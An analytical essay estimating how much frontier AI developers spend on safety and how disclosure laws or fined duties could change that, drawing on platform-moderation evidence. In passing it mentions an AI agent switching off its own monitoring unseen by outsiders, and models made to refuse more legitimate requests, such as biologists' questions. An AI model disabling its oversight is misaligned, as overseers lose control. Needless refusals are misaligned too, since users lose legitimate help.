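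Safety staff numbers are small and poorly defined. Olson (2026) estimated in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's online summary of the column, gives the count as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, leaving roughly 170 at the other two companies combined. Nobody has published the counting method, so it is unclear whether the 373 include people who work on policy or on customers' misuse of the models.

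Facebook reported 40,000 people working in safety and security, about a hundred times as many. Platforms employ many reviewers, but AI developers spend their safety budgets mainly on chips, so for them computing power is more useful to track than headcount.

The total also depends on which costs one counts. The table adds them up for a firm like Anthropic, using revenue of about $67 billion a year. That is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first, third and fourth rows are based on assumptions: 100 specialists at $1 million each, filters and monitoring that take 5% of the computing power serving paying customers, and a one-month delay to a model that would have raised sales by 10%.

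| Item | Added per year | Running total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of safety specialists | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.1% |
| Computing power for safety research | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion | 2.2% |
| Filters and monitoring on customers' requests | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion | 3.0% |
| Revenue lost to one delayed release | $0.6 billion | $2.6 billion | 3.9% |

The widest definition of safety spending gives a total 26 times the narrowest. Delayed releases should be counted because Anthropic says it has delayed models, and limited who could use them at first, so that safety measures could keep pace. Few companies would estimate the cost of these delays and limits.

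OpenAI's total is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI reports that Brockman testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times the 2025 figure. If half went to research, and if OpenAI matched Anthropic's 6%, its safety computing would cost $1.5 billion a year, but no published evidence supports the 6% figure for OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A third would be about $8 billion a year of computing at either company.

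Counting publications is a way to measure safety research without company accounts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of each developer's published research into safety, capabilities and other topics. Companies are hard to compare this way because Google DeepMind lists its papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic choose which posts to put on their websites. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research.

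### How far the platform evidence carries over

As in the platform industry, a handful of firms do most of the work in frontier AI, and people outside those firms would bear most of the harm. Regulators also have to rely on company data, perhaps more heavily than they do with platforms.

METR, an independent evaluator, had privileged access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A regulator with only the public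 report would have had much less basis for suspecting that they had.

The differences matter more for the estimate, and they do not all push it the same way.

Under NetzDG and the DSA, millions of users find and report illegal content without pay. Outsiders cannot see an AI agent switch off its own monitoring inside a company, so they cannot report it. That makes a fine less likely, which lowers the estimated effect on safety spending. Just as platforms can delete doubtful posts, a developer can make its model refuse more requests. Much of the burden would fall on biologists with legitimate questions, and the company would have added very little safety work.

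No AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe as California's law defines one. Regulators can therefore punish only missing precautions and false statements, much as the German and EU fines punished poor procedures and risk assessments. This also lowers the estimate of how much binding rules would increase spending. A catastrophe could destroy the company responsible, which gives managers a reason to spend even without a law. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened its test environments before California had announced an investigation. If fear of disaster already motivates much of the safety spending, a law adds less.

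*Scarce specialists.* Platforms could hire thousands of reviewers within a year. If each of the four AI companies wanted a quarter more safety specialists, together they would need about 93 more people, and many of the candidates would already work for one of the other three. This scarcity would raise spending and reduce the safety each dollar buys, because some of the extra money would go to higher pay. A 20% raise for all 373 current specialists, at $1 million each, would cost about $75 million and add no work.

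Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a statement that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve its own AI. Anthropic gave up one burdensome promise in February 2026 because competitors were carrying on. This pressure to keep up makes pledges weaker than they were for platforms, so a rule that binds every serious rival could achieve more. A rule that leaves out foreign developers would leave some of that pressure in place.

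Some safety work also improves the product. A model that reliably does what customers ask is both safer and easier to sell, so companies would pay for this work anyway and a law would add less. Companies could also relabel research they were already doing as safety work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every computing job so that auditors can separate capability research from other uses. Dean and Larsen think a basic version would fail if companies tried to cheat, and that stronger checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, the error is larger than all of Anthropic's safety research, which uses about 4% of its total.

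Meta could verify advertisers in Taiwan without doing so in other countries. An AI developer can switch some filters on country by country, but a change made in training reaches every user. This makes it more expensive to obey any one government, but it also means that one government's rule can raise safety everywhere.

### An estimate for three kinds of rule

Nobody has published an estimate of how such laws would change a developer's safety spending, so the one below is new, and many of its inputs are judgments. It sets present spending at 100, which represents $1.5 billion a year on specialists and safety research at a firm like Anthropic, so one point is $15 million. The estimate is for about two years from now and assumes the company stays the same size.

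This section compares pledges alone with two kinds of law. The first is a disclosure law like California's, with fines of about $1 million. The second imposes duties like those in the EU's AI Act, and a regulator enforces them with fines tied to turnover.

| Rule and case | Compliance work | New safeguards | Cuts prevented | Gain over pledges | Spending (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges only, low | – | – | – | – | 60 |
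| Pledges only, central | – | – | – | – | 80 |
| Pledges only, high | – | – | – | – | 100 |
| Disclosure law, low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 61 |
| Disclosure law, central | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| Disclosure law, high | 3 | 12 | 0 | 15 | 115 |
| Enforced duties, low | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 | 76 |
| Enforced duties, central | 5 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 115 |
| Enforced duties, high | 7 | 40 | 0 | 47 | 147 |

Each case uses the same assumption about cuts under all three regimes. In the high case, a company would make no cuts even under pledges, so the laws have no cuts to prevent.

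The three cases for safety spending under voluntary pledges are cuts of 40, 20 and 0 points. The highest and lowest are based on TikTok, which cut its EU moderators by about two-fifths in under three years, and Meta, whose number barely moved. The central case is halfway between them. The voluntary hate speech code gives some support for assuming a cut, because the share of reports that platforms reviewed within a day fell from 90% to 64%, or by nearly three-tenths. However, four companies kept scanning for child abuse images in 2026 when they had a legal excuse to stop.

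At a fast-growing company, a cut in safety's share of spending would rarely involve layoffs. Anthropic's computing costs have been growing about fourfold a year, so if spending on safety computing only tripled, its share of the total would fall by a quarter in a year.

Anthropic's own arrangements show that voluntary pledges constrain a company only partly. Anthropic publishes a partly redacted roadmap of safety goals, which it can change, though it says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of people with no financial stake will generally be able to elect most of the board, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The company seems to accept that voluntary arrangements are not enough for the industry, since one of the five aims in its *2026 Public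 Benefit Report* (2026) is for AI safety to become "a universal practice backstopped by law".

The earlier estimate of Meta's DSA compliance costs included $30 million for lawyers and compliance staff, which is 2% of a $1.5 billion safety budget. A disclosure law might cost half that amount in the low case, the same amount in the central case and 50% more in the high case. For enforced duties, the low case adds Meta's $10 million audit, which brings the share to about 3%. The central and high cases use the full range for Meta, $76 million to $100 million. An AI developer would not have millions of appeals to hear, but it would probably have to pay outsiders to test its models. Compliance takes a larger share here than the 2% at Meta because the safety budget is smaller.

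Among platform laws, NetzDG is the best guide to how much a law with small fines would add to spending on new safeguards. If it caused all 1,200 moderation jobs at Facebook's German centres, it accounted for 12% of the roughly 10,000 people then working on safety and security. That share is the high case for a disclosure law. The central case is a quarter of that, because one of the two centres opened before the law. The low case is zero, because audits under the DSA mostly prompted cheap repairs.

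The estimates for enforced duties are based on advertiser verification. Checking advertisers in the EU alone would cost Meta about $2 billion in the first year, or 40% of what it said it spent on safety and security in 2021, and Meta's response in Taiwan showed that it will accept such costs when the fines are large enough. The high case uses this figure. The central case halves it, because it is much easier to prove that an advertiser is unverified than that a safety test is inadequate. The low case divides it by 13, because the fines on Temu and AliExpress were each about a thirteenth of the legal limit.

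**Cuts prevented.** The DSA did not stop X or TikTok from cutting moderators, so in the low case a disclosure law prevents no cuts. In the central case it prevents a quarter of them, a cautious estimate based on Meta's decision to keep its fact-checkers in the EU but not in the United States. Enforced duties prevent a quarter of the cuts in the low case and half in the central case, though the evidence for these two figures is thin. After losing more than half its moderators, X still removed about two-thirds of the illegal posts that HateAid reported, which suggests that a definite legal duty can protect a particular task better than it protects a budget.

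### One firm's expected fine

The central case assumes that a fine can justify 20 points of new safeguards, or $300 million a year. That depends on the company's turnover, and Anthropic's is changing quickly. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives revenue from Anthropic's S-1 filing of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, revenue for 2026 would be about $50 billion. The AI Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, so a fine in 2026 would be based on $4.6 billion and a fine in 2027 on about $50 billion.

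| Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 5% yearly chance | Expected fine at a 25% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 3% of 2025 turnover ($138 million) | $6.9 million | $34 million |
| 3% of 2026 turnover ($1.5 billion) | $75 million | $375 million |

A $1 million fine would not justify the cost of the new safeguards even if it were certain, because a court would have to count 300 separate violations to match that cost for one year. A fine of 3% of 2025 turnover would also be too small even if certain, because a company that grows tenfold in a year would be fined according to its former size. Only a fine of 3% of 2026 turnover is large enough, and only if the yearly chance of being fined is above 20%. Under the DSA, the rate of fines has been about 4% per service per year since the duties began and 12% over the last twelve months.

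Those rates assume fines at the legal maximum. If the Commission again fined about a thirteenth of the limit, the fine in 2027 would be about $115 million. At a 25% chance of being fined, the expected fine would be about $29 million. That would pay for a 2% increase in safety spending, close to the central case for a disclosure law.

The cost could also be much higher than $300 million, a figure that assumes the company can buy the extra computing power. Anthropic says demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so in the short run it might have to take chips away from customers. Computing cost it about 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or $7.8 billion, and paying customers used at most $2.1 billion of that. Each dollar spent on computing for customers therefore brought in more than $7 of revenue on average. At that rate, moving $300 million of computing from customers to safety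 research would cost the company more than $2 billion in sales, which exceeds the maximum fine. The real loss would be smaller, because the company would drop its least profitable customers first and could raise prices.

Taking chips for safety work from capability research would protect current sales but delay the next model. Based on Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan argues that this would cost society less than taking them from paying customers, because so much of the company's computing power already goes to other uses. The company may disagree, since it would lose ground to rivals.

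A regulator that could delay a model's release would have a stronger threat than a fine of the usual size. The baseline's one-month delay would cost about $0.6 billion, roughly five times the $115 million fine. Neither California's law nor New York's created an agency with that power.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time in the central case for enforced duties, where the gain over pledges is 35 points, gives these results.

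| Assumption | Values tried | Gain over pledges |
|---|---|---|
| New safeguards | 3 to 40 points | 18 to 55 |
| Cuts a company would make under pledges | 0 to 40 points | 25 to 45 |
| Share of those cuts that the law prevents | 25% to 75% | 30 to 40 |
| Compliance work | 3 to 7 points | 33 to 37 |

The result depends most on how strongly firms respond to fines, which in turn depends on how often regulators impose them and how large they are. Raising the statutory maximum from 3% to 6% would change little if actual fines stayed at a thirteenth of the limit. Compliance costs, which companies complain about most in public, hardly affect the result.

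The definition of safety spending affects the dollar amount more than any of these. The same 35 points are worth $35 million a year if only specialists' pay counts and about $910 million if filters and delayed releases count too. A legislator who wanted a spending requirement would have to settle the definition first, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue for the broadest one.

### Whether spending is the right thing to measure

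Many safety researchers would object that a company can spend a great deal and remain unsafe. Anthropic, which publishes more about its safety work than most of its rivals, provides good evidence of this. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's bioweapon filters were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, over about 11 months. Somebody needed to check that the filters were on, and because turning on an existing filter costs little, a larger budget would not necessarily have prevented the gap.

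Extra money may also buy less safety than its size suggests. Gan's model assumes that half of all learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ present share)

Under this formula, doubling the share speeds up learning by about a fifth. In the central estimate, enforced duties raise spending, excluding compliance work, from 80 to 110, and safety knowledge would grow about 8% faster than under pledges. The square root is an assumption, so the 8% only illustrates how much smaller the gain in safety can be than the rise in spending.

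The timing of safety spending also matters. In Gan's scenario, an AI developer that devotes 14.8% of its computing power to safety throughout 18 months of very rapid progress lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If it devotes more at the start and less later, at the same cost to customers, the chance falls to 51%. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and does not present it as a forecast. The ranking of the results is more useful than the exact percentages, and it implies that a law requiring the same share every month would waste some of the required spending.

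Spending still deserves attention because the alternatives are worse for rare harms. Researchers can count a platform's failures because illegal posts appear every day. But if an AI developer went ten years without a catastrophe, its record would look the same whether it had taken good precautions or been lucky. Computing power can at least be counted before anything goes wrong. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

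The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 relies on internal teams, independent auditors and board committees, but does not set an amount of computing power for safety research. An auditor under such an arrangement could check both spending and conduct, using the company's logs to measure how much computing power went to safety research each month and a sample of its traffic, including exchanges with contractors, to see whether the filters were on.
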